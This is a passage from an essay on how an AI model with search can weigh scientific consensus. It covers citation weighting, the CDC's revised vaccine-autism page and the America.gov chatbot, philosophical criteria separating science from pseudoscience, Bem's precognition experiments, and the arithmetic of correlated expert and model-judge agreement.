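where *O* is the original score, *C* the number of citations, *N* the number of techniques in the paper, *t* the year in which each technique was introduced, and *Z* a constant that keeps the totals comparable. A technique from 2016 gets a weight of 0.61 and one from 1986 a weight of 0.14. With these weights, support in pure elements such as lead moved away from crystal vibrations and towards other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting can reveal emerging reinterpretations. A simpler explanation is that physicists settled the question for lead decades ago, with techniques that the formula now discounts. A preference for recent work can make an old consensus look weak just because researchers have stopped arguing about it, and an assistant that favours recent search results can make the same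 mistake.

The study does not present its method as a way to resolve the debate. It notes that citations do not necessarily reflect the truth and that its system cannot tell supportive citations from critical ones. It also mentions that complete agreement is hard to reach, even within the research team.

### Official sources that depart from the research

An assistant with search does something similar for each question, but with a few pages instead of 18,000 papers. For health questions, a government agency's page has long been a sensible shortcut, because agencies usually summarise the research accurately. That shortcut has become less reliable in the United States.

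The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. It rewrote the page in November 2025, which stunned its own scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). The CDC answers to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against vaccines for years. The agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk, and explained in a note that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. In the text below the heading, the agency called the same statement not evidence-based.

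The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then said he would support the administration's nominee to run the agency. *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported on 24 July that the page still called the statement not evidence-based. A day earlier, the blogger Pezzulo (2026), in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, had quoted the reason given on the page: "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

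No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, but researchers can work out how large an effect they could have missed. In the Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, vaccinated children had a slightly lower rate of autism than the others, and the margin of error allowed for an increase of at most about 2 per cent. The CDC's wording concerned *infant* vaccines, and children usually get the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after their first birthday. But in 2025 another Danish team reported on the aluminium salts that many infant vaccines contain. Among 1.2 million children, it found no increase in autism with a higher dose. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies that year and again found no link.

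An agency can be ahead of its field, but it would then normally have new research to point to, and an assistant should check for that research. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 Kennedy's own inquiry had not yet produced evidence connecting vaccines with autism. An assistant should therefore attribute the CDC's position to the CDC, and state separately that researchers have looked for a link in very large studies and not found one.

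The US government's chatbot has less freedom to do that. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, with help from Google. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*) and is billed as answering only from such sources. Its health sources include the agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told an audience that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

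Official sources are good enough for many questions. In August, President Trump claimed that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children. When Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked America.gov, the US government's AI chatbot, about this claim, it answered that the CDC issues guidance rather than requiring 72 shots, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also used official price data to contradict Trump's claim that groceries had become much cheaper. That afternoon it refused the grocery question, but by the evening it was answering such questions again. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot also stopped commenting on past elections but continued to contradict the president on other subjects.

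In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions for CBS News about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some right and some wrong. One would expect mixed results from this design, because the accuracy of an answer depends on the page the model summarises. If it faithfully summarises the CDC's page on autism, the user gets a misleading answer. A better model would not help, because the rule on sources excludes most of the research that could correct that answer. The 29,000 sources may also contradict one another, since agencies rarely rewrite all their old pages at once. A model that detected a contradiction could at least alert the user.

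### A procedure for an assistant with search

No single method is reliable enough, so an assistant should look for agreement between sources that different people produced in different ways. When a question matters to the user, the assistant could proceed as follows.

1. Turn the question into exact claims, and separate whether an effect exists from how large it is, what causes it and what anyone should do about it.
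2. Work out which researchers are competent to judge each claim. There may be more than one field, as there was with airborne COVID-19.
3. Look for a recent review, formal assessment or expert survey that describes the field's view directly. Check its date and what it left out.
4. Compare it with a source of another kind, ideally from another country. Two societies that cite the same review count as one source.
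5. Search deliberately for competent dissent in the field's own journals, because a search for confirmation will nearly always find some.
6. If an official body has recently changed its position, look for the research behind the change. If there is none, attribute the position to the body and describe the research separately.
7. Report the finding with its scope and source. "In a 2021 review of 2,718 climate papers, four were sceptical of human-caused warming" is better than "all scientists agree".

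Most questions don't need all seven steps. For the age of the Earth, one good source is enough.

An assistant should report that no consensus exists when recent reviews describe rival answers that competent researchers defend, or when a survey shows divided opinion on the exact claim, as *Nature*'s survey did on quantum mechanics. It should still say what the researchers agree on. Someone who asks what causes superconductivity in cuprates should learn that the electrons form pairs, that magnetic fluctuations are a leading explanation of why, and that physicists have not settled the matter.

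Two other situations can look like expert disagreement in a page of search results. Researchers may not have studied the question, in which case the assistant should say that little evidence exists. Or the assistant may have failed to find a good source, perhaps because the best review is behind a paywall. It should then say that it couldn't find a reliable summary of what specialists think. Saying "experts are divided" would create a false balance, because the assistant doesn't know whether they are.

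## Telling a serious minority view from pseudoscience

An assistant that knows what the experts agree on can tell when a user's claim contradicts them, but not how seriously to take the contradiction. Counting the claim's defenders helps, but calling a doctrine pseudoscience is a judgment about whether its supporters work in a way that could find and correct their mistakes. Wikipedia's four grades mostly leave that judgment to published scientists. Philosophers have argued for about a century over what criteria the scientists should use, which they call the *demarcation problem*.

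### Four attempts at a criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper said he became interested in this problem in 1919. That May, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to see whether the Sun's gravity bent their light as much as Einstein's theory predicted. A clearly different result would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper contrasted this with the work of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. If one man pushes a child into a river to drown it and another man dies trying to save it, an Adlerian can say that both needed to prove their courage. Popper could not think of any behaviour that an Adlerian would have to count against Adler's theory.

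Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. But the flat-Earth theory passes this test despite being pseudoscience. It implies that a ship sailing away should not disappear from the hull upwards, and we can observe that ships do. The philosopher Larry Laudan (1983) pointed out in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that astrologers, water diviners and hunters of the Loch Ness monster would also count as scientists if they could name an observation that would change their minds.

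*Science and Pseudo-Science*, Sven Ove Hansson's 2008 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Popper's view that a doctrine loses its scientific standing if its supporters refuse to accept that an observation has falsified it. But scientists are sometimes right to refuse. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unseen planet but never found it. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

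Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought Popper had concentrated on rare events. In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a theory they already accept, as the astronomers did with Uranus. Astrologers' predictions failed just as often, but the failures gave them no research to do, so Kuhn held that astrology had never been a science. Popper objected that astrologers solve puzzles too. For example, when a horoscope doesn't fit a client's life, some astrologers work backwards to a birth time that would fit better, which they call rectification.

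Imre Lakatos's account of science can explain what is wrong with rectification. He judged whole *research programmes*, series of theories in which each replaces the last. A programme is *progressive* if its new theories make surprising predictions that come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and astronomers saw it that Christmas. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only revise it to fit facts they already know, and Lakatos called such programmes pseudoscientific. Laudan's list of sciences that made almost no progress provides counterexamples, such as human anatomy between 1900 and 1920. Anatomists of that period were not pseudoscientists, and what they taught about the bones of the hand was correct.

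In 1978 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that a theory is pseudoscientific if it has long progressed less than its rivals and its practitioners also make little effort to solve its problems, compare it with alternatives or look at unfavourable evidence. He was writing about astrology, but some astrologers have made that effort. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published in *Nature* a test that astrologers had helped to design. They received people's birth charts and tried to pick each person's personality profile out of three. They expected to be right at least half the time but were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. By Thagard's criterion, astrology practised by a community of such astrologers might not count as pseudoscience, though their horoscopes would be no more accurate than anyone else's. Thagard later replaced this criterion with a list of several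 signs of pseudoscience.

### Laudan's case for dropping the question

Laudan thought philosophers were looking for a criterion of science that did not exist. It would have to fit the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, show that scientific beliefs have better support than other beliefs, and name features that every science has and nothing else has. A necessary condition alone could only rule out fields such as astrology, and a sufficient condition alone could only confirm that fields such as physics are sciences.

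Laudan argued that no feature meets these demands, because the sciences differ too much from one another. Researchers have tested some scientific theories severely and others hardly at all. Carpenters have convincing evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, and literary scholars have convincing evidence that Francis Bacon didn't write Shakespeare's plays. Laudan considered such claims better supported than many assumptions in cosmology or psychology. Progress doesn't set science apart either, since literary critics and military strategists also know more about their subjects than they did a century ago.

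Larry Laudan concluded that philosophers had confused the question of what makes a belief well founded with the question of what makes it scientific. Only the first interested him. He recommended dropping terms such as "pseudo-science", which he called "hollow phrases" that merely express emotion.

This is a strong argument against a single sharp line between science and pseudoscience, but a weaker reason to abandon the word "pseudoscience", because few everyday concepts would meet the same standard. For example, nobody has found a feature that all games and only games share, yet people rarely have trouble recognising a game.

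### The Arkansas trial

In March 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring "balanced treatment" for evolution and "creation science" in its public schools. The law defined creation science by six claims, including the sudden creation of the universe from nothing, a worldwide flood and a relatively recent origin of the Earth. Clergy, parents and others sued the state. Because the US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion, their lawyers set out to show that creation science was religion and not science.

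The plaintiffs in McLean v. Arkansas called the philosopher Michael Ruse as a witness. In the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's *Testimony of Dr. Michael Ruse*, he says that evolution would be falsified if, for example, many mammal fossils appeared in very old rocks, then none for billions of years, then mammals again. He thought creationists avoided claims that could be proved wrong in this way. They accepted biologists' observations that English moths had become darker as soot blackened the trees they rested on, but replied that living things change only within fixed "kinds". Ruse had found no scientific explanation in their books of why change should stop there. One of the state's witnesses put the number of kinds anywhere between 100 and 10,000.

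In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* (1982), U.S. District Judge William Overton adopted Ruse's criteria for science. Under these criteria, science is guided by natural law, explains things by natural law, makes testable claims, holds its conclusions tentatively and is falsifiable. He found that creation science lacked these characteristics and struck down the Arkansas law.

The judge did not treat every heterodox claim this way. The state had also called the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, who believed that comets had brought life to Earth. The judge noted that scientists in general had not accepted this theory, but found that Wickramasinghe had reached it by scientific methods. Creationists, by contrast, started from Genesis and looked for evidence to support it. Members of the Creation Research Society had to affirm that Genesis was historically and scientifically true. Wickramasinghe's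 testimony did not help the state's case, because he said that no rational scientist would believe the Earth was less than a million years old.

Laudan agreed with the verdict but not the reasoning. *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* (Ruse, 2021) quotes his objections at length. Creationists make plenty of testable claims, such as that the Earth is young and that a flood shaped its rocks. Geologists have tested these claims and found them false. A court that calls them untestable spares creationists the much more damaging criticism that they are wrong. Laudan wanted the court to ask which theory the evidence supported better.

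Ruse replied partly on legal grounds. The Constitution forbids teaching religion in public schools but doesn't forbid teaching bad science, so the plaintiffs could not win by showing that creationism was bad science. He also argued that whether a claim is falsifiable depends on how people hold it. Someone who dismisses a ship disappearing over the horizon as an optical illusion, and would explain away any other evidence too, has made the claim that the Earth is flat unfalsifiable. Henry Morris, a leading creationist, had written that people can learn about creation only from the Bible.

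Both were partly right. The retrospective *Creationism on Trial* argues that the ruling didn't depend on the five criteria, because the judge had already found that the legislature meant to promote religion. For the rest of his argument, he needed only the weaker conclusion that creation science was not *good* science. In 2004, parents in Dover, Pennsylvania, sued over the teaching of intelligent design, a later form of creationism. Pennock (2009), in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?*, recalls advising their lawyers to avoid the five criteria. The lawyers relied instead on what Pennock calls a "ballpark" demarcation. Science has ground rules, one of which is to explain things by natural causes, and a position that breaks them is outside science wherever the exact boundary lies. The parents won in 2005. Supporters of intelligent design had often cited Laudan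 to argue that nobody could exclude their view from science, although Laudan thought creationism was bad science and did not belong in the classroom.

An assistant should consider what the user needs to decide. A teacher in Arkansas who asks whether creation science may go on the syllabus needs to know how courts have classified it. If a student asks whether the Earth is 6,000 years old, the assistant should address Laudan's question, which is whether the evidence supports the claim. It can cite the lead isotopes in meteorites, which date the Earth to about 4.5 billion years.

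### Unreliability and warning signs

Hansson thinks the word "pseudoscience" is still useful because it describes a particular way of being wrong. Suppose a palaeontologist mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's. If colleagues point out the error with good arguments, the palaeontologist will probably admit the mistake. A typical creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus* has ready-made ways of avoiding such arguments, so more evidence of the same kind will probably do little to change their mind.

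He calls a claim pseudoscientific if it both conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present that doctrine as the most reliable knowledge. A creationist's denial that humans share ancestors with other primates meets both conditions. A correct description of DNA in a creationist book fails the first. An error about DNA in a good chemistry textbook fails the second and is just a mistake, because no deviant doctrine lies behind it.

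The definition also explains why a theory's label can change over time. Dolby argued in 1987 that the usual criteria don't clearly settle the status of creation science, partly because it resembles respectable science of the eighteenth century. Hansson answers that theories should be judged against the best knowledge available now. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who insisted today that it was exactly true would be ignoring a century of evidence.

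Hansson's definition depends on knowing what the most reliable knowledge is, which he leaves to specialists in the subject. This works well for homeopathy but less well for a serious minority view, which by definition contradicts most specialists. Alfred Wegener presented continental drift as better than the geology of the 1920s, and most geologists of the time would have said that his theory met both of Hansson's conditions for pseudoscience. Telling Wegener from a crank also requires looking at how each of them argues.

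The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci suggests giving up the search for a single feature that separates science from pseudoscience. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of *family resemblance*, in which members of a family resemble one another without any one trait being common to all. Sciences likewise share many features, such as controlled tests and successful predictions, and a field can have more or fewer of them. Pigliucci grades fields by how much they have established empirically and how well their theories explain it. Particle physics does very well on both and astrology very badly. String theory falls in between because it has elaborate mathematics but little experimental support.

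Maarten Boudry, who with Pigliucci edited a 2013 collection of replies to Laudan, accepts a definition like Hansson's but uses a set of signs to apply it. He argues that a theory can be wrong in countless ways, but that there are far fewer ways to make an unreliable theory look reliable, and that these recur across subjects. Hansson's list of seven signs includes experiments that nobody else can repeat, handpicked examples, and tests arranged so that they can only confirm the theory.

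Such lists can get too long. Angelo Fasce collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists. Other philosophers have proposed giving each sign a weight and adding up the score, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weights. The approach is credible because people who disagree about the criteria mostly agree about the cases. Kuhn and Popper both rejected astrology, and hardly any researcher defends dowsing. A sharp answer would be least trustworthy in the disputed cases, such as psychoanalysis.

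### Four questions for an assistant

An assistant can reduce these lists to four questions, which it can usually investigate by searching the literature.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What do supporters do when a prediction fails? | They offer an explanation that others can test, and drop it if it fails too | They blame the test or adjust the theory, and predict nothing new |
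| How do they treat critics? | They answer the best objections and sometimes change their claims | They repeat arguments that critics have already refuted, or attack the critics' motives |
| Have independent researchers got the same result? | Yes, with methods they fixed in advance | Only supporters get it, or it shrinks as the controls improve |
| Does the claim fit well-tested results? | Yes, or supporters can explain the conflict | Well-tested results would have to be wrong, and supporters don't explain why those results looked right |

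The assistant should treat the answers as matters of degree and report the ones that matter, not a total. A single bad answer proves little. The last question counted against Prusiner's claim that a protein could transmit disease without genes, but the claim led to risky predictions. One was that an animal unable to make the protein would not catch the disease. In 1993 Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich reported that mice bred without the gene for the protein resisted scrapie, a brain disease of sheep that researchers can pass to mice.

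An assistant should also consider who is asking for debate. Promoters of homeopathy usually say their theory is compatible with mainstream science, whereas people who deny a scientific result tend to manufacture a controversy about it. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Publishing in journals and inviting replies can be part of that strategy, so an assistant should check whether the dissenters ever concede anything.

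### Parapsychology after Bem

Parapsychologists study alleged abilities such as telepathy and seeing the future. In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem of Cornell University reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in his field. In one of them, students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which had a picture behind it. The computer chose the position at random only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students guessed right 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

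Bem treated critics well, offering his software to anyone who wanted to repeat the experiments. Parapsychologists in general have done better on this question than most outsiders suppose. The American Association for the Advancement of Science admitted their professional association in 1969, and in 2012 parapsychologists at Edinburgh opened a register where researchers could record their plans before collecting data.

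Three independent researchers, Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French, each repeated one of Bem's experiments and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it didn't print straightforward replications. In 2012 it did publish seven experiments by Jeff Galak and colleagues, who tested 3,289 people and found no effect. Bem and colleagues then pooled 90 experiments and reported a small positive average, but pooling cannot remove a bias that many of the experiments share. In the best test, published in 2023, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues had parapsychologists and sceptics agree beforehand on a procedure for the curtain experiment, which ten laboratories then carried out. Participants were right in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures. With that many guesses, chance alone would usually keep the figure within half a percentage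 point of 50, so an effect of the size Bem reported should have been unmistakable.

The field's response to failed predictions has been mixed. Bem's team suggested that the effect appears only in tasks that call for quick reactions. Other researchers could test that, and the 2023 result counts against it because the curtain experiment was one of the quick tasks. Some parapsychologists have instead suggested that a sceptical experimenter can suppress the effect. That would let them dismiss any sceptic's failure to find it, so only believers could test the claim.

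The claim also fits badly with well-tested results. Physicists know of no way that a picture the computer hasn't chosen yet could influence a guess made now. That is a reason to demand much stronger evidence than a hundred students guessing correctly 53 per cent of the time.

Bem's case is hard because he broke few of the rules that psychologists followed in 2011. Many psychologists concluded that something was wrong with the rules. Later that year, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that researchers could find a significant effect 61 per cent of the time when none existed, instead of the intended 5 per cent, if they could choose among outcomes, add participants partway through and drop conditions that didn't work. They used such choices to get a significant but impossible result, that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger.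 In 2015 a large team repeated 100 ordinary psychology studies and got a significant result in only 36 per cent. If failed replications were enough to make a field pseudoscientific, much of psychology would be pseudoscience.

When asked about Bem, an assistant should therefore say that he reported a small effect, that larger experiments with stricter methods did not find it, and that nobody has established a reliable way to produce such an effect. It should not answer by calling parapsychology a pseudoscience. Some parapsychologists have used better safeguards than mainstream psychologists did at the time. The label fits a telephone psychic who takes no interest in this research much better.

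### Low trust is not disproof

Bad answers to the four questions are a reason to trust a body of work less. They can't show that a particular claim is false, and a little arithmetic explains why. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is true, an experiment will find the effect 80 per cent of the time. Careful researchers get a positive result only 5 per cent of the time when the claim is false. After they report one, the chance that the claim is true is

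$$\frac{0.10\times0.80}{0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.05}=0.64$$

Now suppose the researchers take all the liberties that Simmons and colleagues described, so that they get a positive result 61 per cent of the time even when the claim is false. Replacing 0.05 with 0.61 puts the chance that the claim is true at about 13 per cent. Learning that the work was careless therefore lowers the chance from 64 per cent almost to the original 10 per cent. To bring it below 10 per cent, someone has to run a careful experiment and find nothing, which would lower it to about 2 per cent with the same figures.

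Unreliable sources can make true claims, as astrologers did when they taught that the Moon influences the tides. In 1632 Galileo was surprised that Johannes Kepler, of all people, had accepted this idea, which Galileo regarded as an appeal to occult properties. Galileo's own theory, that the Earth's motion causes the tides, was wrong. He had good reason to distrust the astrologers' general methods, but sailors' observations linking the tides to the Moon were evidence regardless of what astrologers taught.

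For the same reason, "this evidence failed" is usually a better answer than "this is pseudoscience". Someone who asks whether to choose a partner by star sign can learn from Carlson's experiment what astrologers said they could do and how they did when tested. They can look the experiment up, object to its design or ask whether anyone has repeated it. The label "pseudoscience" gives them none of this, and an astrologer can easily turn the conversation into an argument about who gets to define science. The label may also be too broad, as it was for acupuncture on Wikipedia.

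The label "pseudoscience" is sometimes useful. If someone asks directly whether astrology is a pseudoscience, the assistant should say yes and give the reasons. A user who keeps finding new studies in favour of homeopathy may also need to hear that its supporters tend to promote favourable trials and neglect the reviews that found those trials too weak. Even then, the assistant should look at the new study, because a trial can be well designed even if a homeopath ran it.

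## How much agreement among experts is worth

The weight of a consensus depends on how the experts came to agree. Their agreement is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on experts agreeing on it or on how careful its supporters are.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. More generally, if expert X already believes a claim, the agreement of expert Y adds weight only when

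$$P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ believes it, and it is true}) > P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ believes it, and it is false})$$

Expert Y's agreement with expert X is evidence for X's claim only if Y is more likely to accept X's true claims than X's false ones. If Y accepts everything X says, or accepts 80 per cent of X's claims whether they are true or false, Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y would accept 90 per cent of X's true claims and only 30 per cent of the false ones, Y's agreement triples the odds that the claim is true. Y might manage this by running a separate experiment, or just by reading X's paper critically enough to catch most mistakes.

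### A hundred experts

Suppose 100 experts, each right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, split 97 to 3. If their mistakes are independent, each vote in favour multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Only the margin matters, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out. The odds therefore shift by

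$$1.5^{\,97-3}=1.5^{94}\approx 3.6\times10^{16}$$

Even a claim that began with one chance in a million would end up practically certain.

Real experts share teachers, textbooks, instruments and data, so they also share mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. A standard approximation, from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, gives that number as

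$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of experts and *ρ* is the correlation between the mistakes of any two of them. *ρ* is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives about 4.8 independent opinions. If those opinions split in the same proportions as the original votes, the margin is about 4.5, and the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the power of 4.5, or about 6. A 52–48 split among 100 independent experts would shift the odds almost as much. Multiplying the odds by 6 would raise a claim's chance of being true from 10 per cent to only about 40 per cent.

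Consulting more experts of the same kind barely helps. If their opinions have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of them provides no more evidence than five independent opinions. Lowering the correlation to 0.05 raises the shift in the odds to about 600 to 1. If the correlation stays at 0.2 but each expert is right 80 per cent of the time, the shift is about 500 to 1.

This is a rough model. Kish's formula describes how precise an average is, and turning votes into odds goes beyond that purpose. Nobody knows the true correlation for most scientific questions, so 0.2 is only an assumption. The version that treats experts as independent is also hard to believe. If 100 independent experts were each right 60 per cent of the time, they would usually split about 60 to 40 and would almost never reach 97 to 3. So when scientists split 97 to 3, either they are right much more than 60 per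 cent of the time on that kind of question, or something other than the truth has made them agree.

Researchers have measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model-based judges choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at over 90 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on how pairs of sentences relate. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. A developer who has several models vote on a disputed claim should therefore not treat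 their votes as independent, even when they all agree.

### What makes scientists' agreement worth more

Goldman's condition seems to make scientists' agreement count for less if they have talked to one another. Miller (2013) objects in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that scientists who divide up the work, rely on one another's results and argue about them often reach better conclusions than they would alone. Miller instead asks what best explains the agreement. On this account, knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree.

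- **Social calibration.** The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim. On quantum mechanics, physicists meet this condition for the mathematics but not for its interpretation.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Geologists have this for the age of the Earth. The biologists who believed in 48 human chromosomes had little more than crowded microscope slides, on which they expected to count 48.
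- **Social diversity.** The experts differ in funding, background and outlook. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, with several kinds of study behind it. Anyone who then learned that tobacco companies had funded all the studies would have a better explanation of the agreement than its truth.

A formal statement can hide a failure to meet these conditions. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of radiation in which leading geneticists presented themselves as agreeing, although they disagreed considerably about which doses were safe. According to the historical work that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

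In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, the historian of science Oreskes bases trust partly on scientists' long engagement with the natural world, much as we trust plumbers because plumbing is what they do. But she thinks the evidence is not enough without the social process in which scientists check one another's claims by questioning speakers at conferences, reviewing papers before publication and later trying to build on the results. This helps meet Goldman's condition, because a scientist who has looked hard for a mistake would probably have objected to a false claim. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, Oreskes listed consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values as the five elements of her account, and argued that none is enough alone.

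Peer review is probably the weakest of these checks, since reviewers rarely see the raw data. Attempts to use a result are a stronger check. If a chemist's new compound doesn't behave as reported, experiments that rely on it will fail, whatever the experimenters were taught. Young researchers can also make their names by overturning an accepted result, so some will try.

Using different methods does the most to make experts' judgments independent. Suppose three fields that use different methods each contain 100 experts who split 97 to 3, with a correlation of 0.2 within each field and none between fields. Each field shifts the odds by about 6 to 1, and together they shift them by about 240 to 1. With the same split and correlation, 300 experts in a single field would shift the odds by less than 7 to 1.

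### Choosing between two experts

Often a user has only two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a person who can't judge the subject might use to choose between them.

1. **Arguments.** The listener usually can't check an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can give them too.
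2. **Agreement from other experts.** Numbers count only as far as the experts are reliable and at least partly independent. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.
3. **Credentials.** A degree shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. It therefore carries over whatever mistakes those experts share.
4. **Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies sponsored.
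5. **Track record.** An outsider can't work out when the next eclipse will be, but can see whether it arrives on the day the astronomer named.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. They are easiest to check where predictions soon come true or fail, as in astronomy or weather forecasting, and much harder to check where someone predicts the effects of diet over forty years. *No Trespassing!*, a reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic and casts doubt on whether such evidence reliably improves a novice's judgment.

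An assistant can look up funding, retracted papers and old predictions much faster than most users. It should tell the user which of these it found, because the user can't check "Dr A is more credible" alone.

### Whether an expert's word replaces other reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the matter rather than be weighed alongside them. She says the belief *preempts* those reasons, meaning that the person still has them but stops using them. *Epistemic Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a further consequence, that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite.

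The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes, but follows their own judgment whenever they feel sure enough. They will do as well as the authority when they follow it and worse when they don't. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green about 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only about 62 per cent.

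In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) replies that an expert's word can be one reason among others and still outweigh the rest. A small calculation supports her. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, a user does so 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert is then right about 93 per cent of the time when the two agree and about 86 per cent of the time when they disagree. A user who weighs the expert's answer together with their own reasons therefore sides with the expert every time, as Zagzebski recommends, but their confidence is more accurate than that of a user who always says 90 per cent.

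The calculation works only if users know how reliable they are. A user who is right 60 per cent of the time but feels 95 per cent sure will overrule the expert whenever they disagree, and so gain nothing from the expert. It is safer for such a user to replace their own judgment with the expert's.

Users can also count the same evidence twice. Grundmann, who defends replacement, points out in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert has typically already considered the layperson's evidence. A user might offer a cold April as a reason to doubt global warming, but the temperature record that climate scientists use already includes that April.

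Lackey's strongest objection concerns experts who say something absurd. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. She allows the patient to stop treating the doctor as an authority, but Lackey asks how the patient could recognise the absurdity after setting aside everything else they knew about pills. Grundmann answers that an expert's word replaces only reasons from the expert's own field, so general knowledge can still count against it. He also warns that true claims can sound absurd. For example, if someone adds 12 metres to a rope pulled tight around the Earth's equator and lifts it evenly all the way round, it will hang about 1.9 metres above the ground, which most people find hard to believe.

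Lackey concludes that we should treat experts as advisers. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but she knows this only because a competent colleague told her. She is right, but she can't answer any of his questions about the diagnosis. An assistant that can report only that scientists agree leaves the user in much the same position as that patient. Lackey also suggests choosing advisers partly by how well they explain and listen, which is riskier advice because a homeopath may well have more time to listen than a busy hospital doctor.

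Replacing one's own judgment with the experts' is a reasonable rule for someone who has to decide quickly and knows little about the subject. Weighing the experts' view alongside one's own reasons is better for someone with new evidence, such as a patient who has noticed a side effect that the doctor doesn't know about. An assistant can tell these users apart by asking why they doubt the experts and checking whether the experts have already considered those reasons.

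### Three dissents that succeeded

People who distrust a consensus often cite dissenters who turned out to be right, but early dissenters rarely had the evidence that we have now.

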